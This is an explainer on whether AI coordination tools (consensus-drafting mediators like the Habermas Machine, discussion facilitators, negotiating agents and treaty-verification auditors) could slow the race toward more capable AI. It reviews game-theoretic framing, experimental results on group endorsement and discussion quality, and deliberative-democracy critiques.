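# Can AI assistants improve human cooperation enough to reduce the pressure for more capable AI?

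## The proposal and the tests it has to pass

Coordination tools are AI systems that help people reach, check or keep agreements. Some draft statements that a divided group could sign, some run discussions, some bargain for a client, and some check whether the parties to a deal are keeping their promises. Since 2025, several researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for building such tools quickly. They reason that companies and governments race to develop more capable AI partly because they cannot agree on a better alternative, and that tools that help them agree could slow the race.

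The proposal responds to a worry about AI systems well beyond today's. The alignment problem is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, and nobody has shown how to solve it for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan" for doing so, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). More time would help, and the obvious way to get it is to slow AI development, but two pressures work against that.

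### Race pressure and benefit pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to build more capable AI because a rival may do so first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

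The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A company would rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing while its rival slows, both slowing, both racing, and slowing while its rival races. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get their third-best outcome, when they could have had their second-best by both slowing. States can be in the same position. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

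Suppose instead that each company would rather see both slow down than race ahead alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will slow down if it is confident that the other will, so better information and some trust can be enough to get both to do it. A prisoner's dilemma also needs something like a penalty for cheating, or repeated dealings in which a cheat loses future cooperation.

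Benefit pressure is the incentive to build more capable AI because people want what it could deliver, such as cures or growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary mortality. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. To take invented numbers, if a person expects 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 if it goes well, an immediate launch is better on average than never launching at any risk of death below 90 percent. Bostrom's models also allow for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, and for people who value near years above distant ones.

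That calculation doesn't depend on having a rival, so a world government could reach the same answer. An agreement between rivals would therefore relieve race pressure but not benefit pressure, even if they kept it faithfully.

### What the tools are

An AI mediator proposes statements or terms that all parties might accept. One example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground for divided groups. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes a more ambitious design in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. That mediator would take in confidential information from every side, search for deals they would all like, and propose them without revealing that information. Forethought concedes that no design can make honesty the best strategy in every case unless the parties give up many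 deals that would have been good for them.

An AI facilitator manages a group's discussion, for example by summarising or drawing out quiet members, but doesn't propose the outcome. This distinction is less clear in real products. Forethought's "fast facilitation" system would interview between 3 and 300 people separately and map where they agree and differ. It would then propose a consensus statement and revise it in response to complaints. Once it proposes the statement, the facilitator has become a mediator, and whoever controls the statement's wording has some power over the result.

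A negotiating agent bargains on behalf of one party, called its principal. In Forethought's design, the agent reads the background documents, asks the principal about preferences it cannot infer, and negotiates with the other side's agent, usually through a neutral mediator. It then brings the principal a proposal and an analysis of the downsides of holding out for more.

Verification means checking that parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. If one organisation wants to reassure another without sharing its files, the two could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor would examine the first organisation's data, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions to both, along with any sign that someone had tried to distort them. Its operators would then delete the data. Two AI companies might use such an auditor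 to show that neither had started a training run above an agreed size.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of directing AI research at cooperation predates its use as an answer to the AI race. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observed that machine learning research had focused heavily on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They wanted more work on situations with at least some common interest, which they thought were far more typical of life. They argued that cooperation draws on four capabilities, which they illustrated with pandemic preparedness. Governments must understand one another well enough to find a fair division of costs, communicate about sensitive matters such as an outbreak at home, commit to sharing supplies they will be tempted to hoard in a crisis, and have institutions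 to sustain the arrangement.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished this work from alignment, which is a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that serves them, while cooperation is a "horizontal" problem among several parties whose wishes all count. Solving alignment completely could still leave the horizontal problem unsolved, since two perfectly obedient AI systems might serve bitter rivals. The global problems they listed as worth solving ranged from disarmament to climate change but did not include the race to build AI.

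Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made that connection in March 2025, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The "existential" risks of the title are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. They name three clusters of AI applications worth speeding up:

- Epistemic tools help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. Forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers belong here.
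- Coordination tools help groups with different interests act together. Automated negotiation, the authors suggest, could help companies and nations find and commit to "mutually desirable alternatives to racing", and other systems could verify treaties or even enforce parts of them.
- Risk-targeted tools address a particular danger, as when AI automates alignment research or screens for dangerous pathogens.

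The clusters reinforce one another. Forecasts that both sides trust could bring their expectations closer together before they bargain. Better information security, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt class as risk-targeted, would make it harder for powerful models to spread, which would make it easier for their owners to agree not to rush.

Much of the case depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. The market will supply many useful applications anyway, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can separate one level of capability from the next, and a modest speed-up might put a protective tool in place before the danger it guards against arrives. The proposed methods are mundane: collecting specialised training data, writing benchmarks, building interfaces that decision-makers will want to use, and persuading company leaders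 to set computing power aside. Under the proposal, perhaps 30 percent of the people who work on existential risk would ideally take this up. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, draws heavily on the article that made the proposal but suggests a few hundred people for now, because the field is young and some projects could do harm.

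The other part of the case is that anyone can begin. Campaigners who want to delay a technology usually need the consent of everyone who could build it, because one developer's breakthrough is enough and other investors can replace one who withdraws. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats this as an advantage for people building tools, since a team that wants a better negotiation tool can build one and few people will try to stop it. The argument is sound for building tools but weaker for using them, because adoption still requires consensus. A negotiation tool does nothing between two rivals until both accept it, and an inspection tool needs the cooperation of the party under inspection.

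Raymond Douglas (2025) made a bolder claim in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, published that July. Douglas argues that because almost nobody wants the world to end, humanity would destroy itself only through a failure of collective action, institutional steering or general understanding. Douglas then proposes that a society above some threshold of competence in these areas, possibly a high one, could largely eliminate the catastrophic risks it creates for itself, perhaps for good. The existence of such a threshold does not follow from the first argument. Even if every self-made disaster traces back to poor collective reasoning, there may be no attainable level of reasoning that would prevent them all. Douglas thinks the threshold may be within reach because AI, as it becomes more dangerous, will also make possible "genuinely unprecedented levels of coordination".

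A society above the threshold could "sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary" by declining to build systems it did not know how to control. Douglas thinks this might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment work, but acknowledges several difficulties. Adoption could be very hard, most of all in international coordination and democratic oversight. A dictatorship would be the easy way to make a civilisation coherent, so the tools have to strengthen governments and public control over them at the same time. And some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI to get medical advances in time to save their families, which is a clear case of benefit pressure.

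### A substitute or a complement

These writings support two versions of the strategy. In the strong version, companies and states coordinate well enough to hold back together instead of racing, and society postpones the most dangerous systems until it knows how to make them safe. Douglas describes this as what happens "in the limit", when the tools and institutions are fully developed.

In the weak version, the tools complement regulation and safety research. They might help a regulator hear from more people, or help two governments find the wording of a treaty, while laws and technical work contribute most. The Forethought appendices take this view. They say slowing down risky developments "should be part of the portfolio", but consider it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools. Qureshi also sees a role for regulation, and perhaps for campaigns to pause frontier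 development, alongside building tools.

### Seven tests

Seven conditions stand between a chatbot that helps in a meeting and a slower AI race. A tool can meet several of them and fail the next. The strong version has to meet all seven. The weak version can succeed with most of them only partly met, because a law or an inspectorate might supply what the tools lack, but it also fails if the tools, on balance, increase the pressure for more capable AI.

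1. The tools produce more agreement. Groups that use them should end up closer together, or readier to sign something, than groups that work unaided or with a human in the same role. Researchers often measure this by endorsement, meaning how strongly members say they agree with a statement or decision.

2. Decisions get better. People can warmly endorse a mistake, so decision quality needs an outside standard, such as a known right answer or the total value of a deal. Two companies might happily agree on a safety test that misses the very danger they feared.

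3. Variety and independence survive. If every delegation consults the same few models, the delegates may converge because of the models and not because of one another's reasons. Homogenization is the resulting loss of variety in what people think, write or propose. Steering is a separate failure, in which the AI system, its maker or a participant who games it moves the outcome. Either one can raise endorsement while making it worth less as a sign that the plan is sound.

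4. The tools remove the obstacle that actually blocks restraint. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often go to war when a cheaper settlement exists because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. A mediator may help with the information. Verification may help with a commitment problem, in which parties would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Neither does much about a government that would rather win the race than see it end, or about a public that wants the cures.

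5. The resulting deal holds. In a prisoner's dilemma the best outcome of all is to race while the other side keeps its word, so a signature by itself makes cheating more attractive. Someone has to be able to detect a breach early, and the response has to cost the cheat more than the head start is worth.

6. The tools do not add more demand for capability than they remove. A firm whose negotiating agent keeps losing to a rival's has a new reason to want a stronger model. For automated negotiation in particular, the Forethought appendices predict a very small net effect on the pace of AI, with extra hype drawing investment in and the new projects drawing talent away from other AI work.

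7. All this happens in time. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts several paths. On one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvement that ends in superintelligence, and the institutions that must respond are much like today's. On another, AI is already part of how people find information and make decisions before the most powerful systems appear, and coordination on a large scale may have become feasible. The proposal depends on something like the latter. The kinds of tool will not all arrive together, either. The Forethought sketches rank six technologies roughly by how achievable they are with present methods, with group facilitation at the top and confidential monitoring, which rivals would need in order to trust a pact, at the bottom.

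## Writing a statement that a divided group will endorse

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine for groups that disagree about a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Its makers, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who in their reading held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Their October 2024 paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reported experiments with 5,734 adults living in the UK.

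### From private opinions to a group statement

The system works as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who hears each party in private before proposing anything. Members do not talk to one another. Groups of about five people typically discussed three questions in an hour, and each question went through the same steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
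2. A generative model, which is a language model with extra training in writing group statements, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidates.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, reads one member's opinion alongside each candidate and predicts how that member would rank them. It does this for every member.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has several winners to show the group.
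5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the reward model has 1.4 billion. Tessler and colleagues trained the generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on those participants' rankings. For each member, the reward model gives every candidate *x* a score *r(x)*, and a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into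 probabilities:

P(member prefers *x* to *y*) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

If two candidates have equal scores, the member is equally likely to prefer either one, and if *x* scores one point higher, the member is expected to prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the rankings people gave. For a new member, the system sorts the candidates by score.

To find out which parts mattered, the team also ran versions of the system without the extra writing training, the simulated election, or both. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, reports that the election contributed most to endorsement. So the system's advantage came more from predicting what each member would accept than from fluent writing. The team also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, to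 predict people's rankings without special training. The explainer *Habermas Machine* reports that Gemini did better than chance but worse than the small reward model in every comparison.

The same explainer describes a session on compulsory voting. The winning initial statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still disagreed.

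### Counting the votes

Suppose five members rank three statements, A, B and C. Two rank A first, B second and C third. Two rank C first, B second and A third. The last ranks B first, A second and C third. If the group counted only first choices, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last.

Comparing the statements in pairs gives a different result. The member who put B first prefers it to both A and C. The two who put C first prefer B to A, and the two who put A first prefer B to C, so B beats each rival 3 to 2. Only one member puts B first, but nobody puts it last, which makes it a good candidate for common ground.

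Voting theorists call a candidate like B a Condorcet winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Sometimes there isn't one. For example, in a group of nine, four members might rank the statements A, B, C, while two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another.

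The Schulze method resolves such a circle by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of members on the winning side. C beats A directly with a strength of 5. A beats B with a strength of 7 and B beats C with a strength of 6, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 6. This is stronger than C's victory over A, so the method places A above C. A also finishes above B, because A's direct victory over B has a strength of 7 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5, so A wins.

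The method also handles near-identical candidates, which matters because a language model that drafts 16 statements from the same opinions will often repeat itself. Suppose three members of a group prefer statement X, two prefer statement Y, and the model has written three trivially different versions of X. If only first choices counted and each of X's supporters liked a different version best, each version would get one vote and Y would win with two, even though the majority prefers X.

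Duplicates can cause the opposite problem in a system that awards points for rank. If X and Y are the only options and each first place earns one point, X wins by 3 to 2. Suppose a slightly worse copy of Y is added, and a first place now earns two points and a second place one. X gets six points from its three supporters. Y gets three points from them as their second choice and four from its own two supporters, so Y wins by 7 to 6. Under the Schulze method, X still wins because it beats both Y and the copy by 3 to 2. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

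Rankings do not record how strongly anyone feels. If three of five members put the same statement first, it wins every pairwise contest, however much the other two dislike it. An earlier 2022 version of the system instead combined predicted levels of agreement, and its designers could set it to favour the group's average or its unhappiest member. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that this approach assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. With a ranked vote, a minority has to rely mostly on the drafting and the critiques for protection.

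### Experiments with human groups

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the AI, but not how a critique might have improved either. They preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

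The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Participants tended to favour longer statements, but the AI's advantage in endorsement remained after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Only 439 of the project's 5,734 participants took part in this comparison.

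Critiques improved the statements further. In three larger cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. To test whether they did so merely because they had put effort into the critiques and wanted to see a result, the team ran a control with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they ranked were generated without using the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

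People's views also moved closer together. The team measured this with a group agreement index, the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. After mediation, the index rose by about 9 points in each of the first two cohorts and about 6 in the third. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

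When one member of a five-person group moves from the minority to the majority, the index rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. Participants said in 60 percent of rounds that their view had stayed the same, and in 30 percent that it had moved closer to the group's.

In another 75 groups, with 372 participants, members read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Their agreement index did not change, so reading one another's opinions was not enough to bring them together. But these members could not reply to one another or ask questions, so the experiment does not compare AI mediation with an ordinary discussion.

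An exploratory analysis found that in rounds the human mediator won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. Private mediation may therefore bring people together whether a person or an AI writes the statement. Tessler and colleagues accept this possibility and put more weight on the AI's practical advantages. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, and a person cannot read a thousand opinions for every local dispute.

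### Majorities and minorities

About 77 percent of rounds in the three main cohorts began with some disagreement. Opinion moved towards the majority in 29 to 32 percent of these rounds and towards the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

The text of the statements moved the other way, toward the minority's opinions. To measure this, the team used an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minority members made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

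That is good evidence that the system's statements don't simply favor the majority, though the measure is rough. Positions on the line accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. The measure also captures a statement's position but not whose reasons it includes, so a statement could soften its conclusion to suit a minority and still leave out that minority's main argument.

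The team also checked whether people drifted towards the majority because most of the statements they saw leaned that way. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not shift measurably further towards the majority.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who meet to consider a public issue. In April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people for an online assembly that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Endorsement was about as high as among the paid volunteers in the earlier experiments, and the agreement index rose again.

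Because every group discussed the same questions, the team could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions out of nine:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
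| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The team had not planned this analysis as a main test, and with nine questions, some changes could be due to chance.

When groups shift in the same direction, people may have found the same reasons persuasive, or the language model's statements may have leaned the same way in every group. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of the statements and the direction in which each group moved. This makes a crude political slant less likely, but the model could still have had a subtler influence, for example through which arguments it included.

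The assembly also left out the stages in which members of a real assembly gather facts and question experts, so it tested the drafting of common ground only among people relying on what they already knew.

### Limits of the evidence

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. They also had no critique round, the stage that produced the largest preferences in the other experiments. A professional who could question the members and revise a draft might have done better. The AI also had the advantage of training on thousands of judgments from people much like those it would face. The 56 to 44 result supports the modest conclusion that a specialised AI system can write a first draft at least as acceptable as a briefly trained amateur's.

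The endorsements also weren't binding, so participants lost nothing by endorsing a compromise on the retirement age. A company director who endorses a statement on AI development, by contrast, might have to give up a product launch. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. Their system relies on participants giving sincere opinions, and someone who used it repeatedly might learn to overstate a position to pull the result their way.

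They do suggest, more speculatively, that several nations could use such a system to negotiate the text of international regulations. The system might handle an opening phase and leave the high-stakes details to existing methods of negotiation. The parties would first have to agree to use it.

A group can also endorse a statement that is wrong. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Their questions were mostly about policy and values and had no agreed correct answers, so the experiments could not measure the quality of the groups' decisions.

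Groups can agree without being accurate, even on a task with a known correct answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replaced each member of 100 human groups with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer. The human groups had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In comparisons that made the two kinds of group more alike, full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points more common among the AI groups, and it did not track their accuracy. This shows why counting unanimous groups cannot replace checking their answers. It does not show that the Habermas Machine leads people into error, because these groups had no mediator.

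A statement can also win support by being vague. Everyone at a conference on AI safety could endorse "powerful AI should be developed responsibly" while holding incompatible plans. Tessler and colleagues found their statements informative in groups of five but warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland ones. *Agora* (2026), a study of a tool that teaches people to find consensus, scores statements on whether they are specific enough to act on, give reasons, and engage with opposing views. Researchers could report such scores alongside endorsement to show whether statements became vaguer as agreement rose.

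### The objection from deliberative theory

Several critics argue that the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of the philosopher it is named after. In deliberative democracy, the tradition Habermas helped to found, political decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have justified them to one another through public argument. On this view, a system that collects private opinions and searches for the most acceptable wording leaves out the public argument that makes a decision legitimate.

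*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Habermas does say that people who deliberate must be oriented towards agreement, by which he means open to persuasion. Someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically rather than deliberating. But it does not follow that deliberation should aim to produce agreement or that it has failed without it. Habermas even called consensus "unattainable" in a late article, and he expected both the results and the rules of deliberation to remain open to challenge.

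The machine's procedure, by contrast, always ends with a winning statement. Palomo Hernández points out that it cannot conclude that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also starts from Habermas and is friendlier to the use of AI, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can create. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas sees consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse, not as the goal that should organise it. Some scholars, however, think Habermas does treat consensus as the built-in goal of communication, and criticise him for it.

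The critics object to private participation because members of these groups never have to defend a claim to the person it affects or hear that person's answer. This objection does not depend on how anyone reads Habermas. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people, because it helps them understand the values behind a position. Sætra notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. The machine may have found only a "linguistic compromise" that did not resolve the underlying tension.

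Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement can therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which helps prepare for a vote or further negotiation. Members might also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. The statements are non-binding proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject.

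If a statement can report a disagreement, the process need not produce a false consensus. But the experiments trained the system on agreement. Participants rated statements by answering the question "do you personally agree with this statement?", and the reward model learned from rankings of agreement. This training did not specifically favour an accurate description of a dispute over a pleasing compromise. A mediator built for the 2026 definition would need different training data, perhaps including ratings of how well each side recognises its own position in the text.

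There is also a dispute about why people changed their minds. Palomo Hernández attributes the changes to a machine that proposed what it predicted people would accept, rather than to argument among peers. Tessler and colleagues could argue that a good synthesis helped people see what they shared, since reading other members' opinions had no effect on agreement in their control groups. Both accounts fit the data. Telling them apart would take an experiment in which some groups argue face to face, others receive AI statements, and members of both later explain the other side's reasons.

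Private participation lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will judge them. In surveys, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But Tessler and colleagues concede that the format may do little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the participants don't trust one another. Trust matters more for some tasks than for others. Neighbours who need wording for a petition can perhaps do without it, but rival AI companies that had agreed on a limit would have to rely on one another to keep to it long after the mediator had finished its draft.

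### Newer models

The original experiments used an old model, and a far more capable one might write better statements, predict people's preferences more accurately, or persuade them more effectively. Testing this would require repeating the human experiments with a current model and professional mediators, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest studies replace the human participants with some kind of model.

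*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. It scores statements by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability, and uses an "egalitarian" version meant to reflect how well a statement serves the worst-off member of the group. Drafting more candidates did not clearly improve the average score, which was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty. A simpler method, which samples several statements and keeps the best, scored better throughout.

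This is weak evidence about what people would endorse, because a person may dislike a statement that a language model rates as probable. Tessler and colleagues ranked statements by the probability Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned to their wording, and those rankings matched people's choices less well than the reward model's rankings did.

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as mediators in simulated disputes across several domains. Even the best model closed only about a third of the gap between the consensus the parties reached without a mediator and full consensus, and performance varied sharply with the social and psychological conditions of the dispute. The mediators had to respond as a conversation unfolded, which is harder than drafting from a fixed set of opinions. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 findings, but it is evidence against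 assuming that general progress in language models has solved mediation. Simulated disputants are an uncertain guide to real ones, however. Shao found that AI groups agreed far more often than the people they replaced.

The same uncertainty affects designs that delegate more of the process to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that keeps the single consensus statement and the Schulze method but gives each user an AI representative, which writes candidate statements and ranks everyone else's. Users can edit what their representative writes, and the system then recounts the rankings. The representatives' rankings determine the winner, whereas the Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings only to decide which drafts people see before they vote. An error in predicting what someone wants can therefore change Habermolt's result unless that person notices it.

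## Facilitating a discussion so that the group decides better

An AI facilitator helps people discuss a question with one another and leaves the conclusion to them, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts statements for people who never speak to one another. Researchers can test whether a facilitator helps by asking members how satisfied they are, checking how far they agree, scoring the quality of their arguments, or comparing their decision with an outside standard.

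A group can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Its members could argue politely, agree unanimously and leave satisfied, but still choose badly because the one person who knew about a problem didn't mention it.

### Measuring arguments and decisions

The Discourse Quality Index measures how well people argue. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published it in 2003 for use on parliamentary debates, and *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to online chat. A language model gives each relevant message seven scores. Three cover how far the writer engages with the conversation, how fully they justify their position and what kind of reasons they give. Another three cover their respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and the last covers any attempt to build consensus.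 The seven scores are added up for each message, and a group's result is the average of its messages' totals.

A message such as "I'm against it" scores low on the index. In a discussion of live facial recognition, one high-scoring participant acknowledged that the technology had advantages, called public scanning "too wide a dragnet", and suggested searches backed by warrants instead. But the index does not check facts, so a courteous, well-reasoned message can score high even if it relies on a false figure.

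To measure the quality of a group's decision, researchers need a task with a known answer. Psychologists often use a hidden-profile task, which dates back to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. The experimenter divides the facts among the members so that the group can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

For example, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and the participants knew this. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The number of exceptional ratings therefore depended on who was looking:

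| Ratings seen by | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts out favouring a different candidate, and only the pooled ratings show that A is best. Groups often fail at such tasks because people tend to repeat facts that everyone already has, quieter members don't share what they know, and the group settles on a favourite too early.

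### Before the discussion

Li and colleagues tested whether people argue better if an AI helps them think first. They randomly assigned 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three, to one of three seven-minute activities. Some chatted with an AI that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a question about US policy by text, such as whether people should have to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

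Groups that had prepared with the AI scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups whose members had reflected alone (d = 0.27). The statistic *d*, known as Cohen's d, expresses a difference between two averages in terms of how widely the scores vary:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / pooled standard deviation

A *d* of 0.31 would be a difference of 0.62 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, about 62 percent of the AI-prepared groups score above the average video group, compared with 50 percent if the AI had no effect. If one group is picked at random from each condition, the AI-prepared group scores higher about 59 percent of the time. This is a modest effect, but the preparation takes only seven minutes with a chatbot.

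The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the effect compared with the video was larger (*d* = 0.38). In the 88 groups without opposing views, discussion quality was similar in all conditions. Reflecting alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

The AI seems to have led some people to rethink the policy sooner, without pushing them towards new opinions. Before the discussion, 30 percent of those who had talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of those who had watched the video. But by the end, the average change was about the same in every condition.

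The scoring has a weakness because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both asked the questions and judged the transcripts. If its questions taught people to write in a style that it rates highly, scores could rise without any deeper improvement. Li and colleagues compared its judgments with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages, which makes this less likely. There was also no agreed right answer on the policies, so the experiment can't show whether better arguments led to better decisions.

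### During the discussion

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had participants divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group of three held three five-minute discussions, each about how to split a budget between a different three of the charities. Each member privately chose a split before and after each discussion. Groups whose members chose more similar splits after discussion had more influence on the final donations.

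One study of 204 people compared AI facilitators built on three models. A second study, of 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitation against having no facilitator. In one style, the AI mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions to address them.

Neither style significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after its first discussion. Average satisfaction was the same, 4.5 out of 5, with either style or no facilitator. But participants significantly preferred the facilitated rounds when they compared all three. Many said that the AI had made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts don't support this. Members took turns about as unevenly as before, and each group's human members sent slightly fewer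 messages per round, 14 instead of 15.

The facilitators did affect where the money went, which measures of satisfaction and consensus alone would not have shown. Groups allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. These analyses were exploratory, but Parisi and colleagues plausibly suggest that a facilitator can give one member's unusual proposal more weight by restating it in a neat summary.

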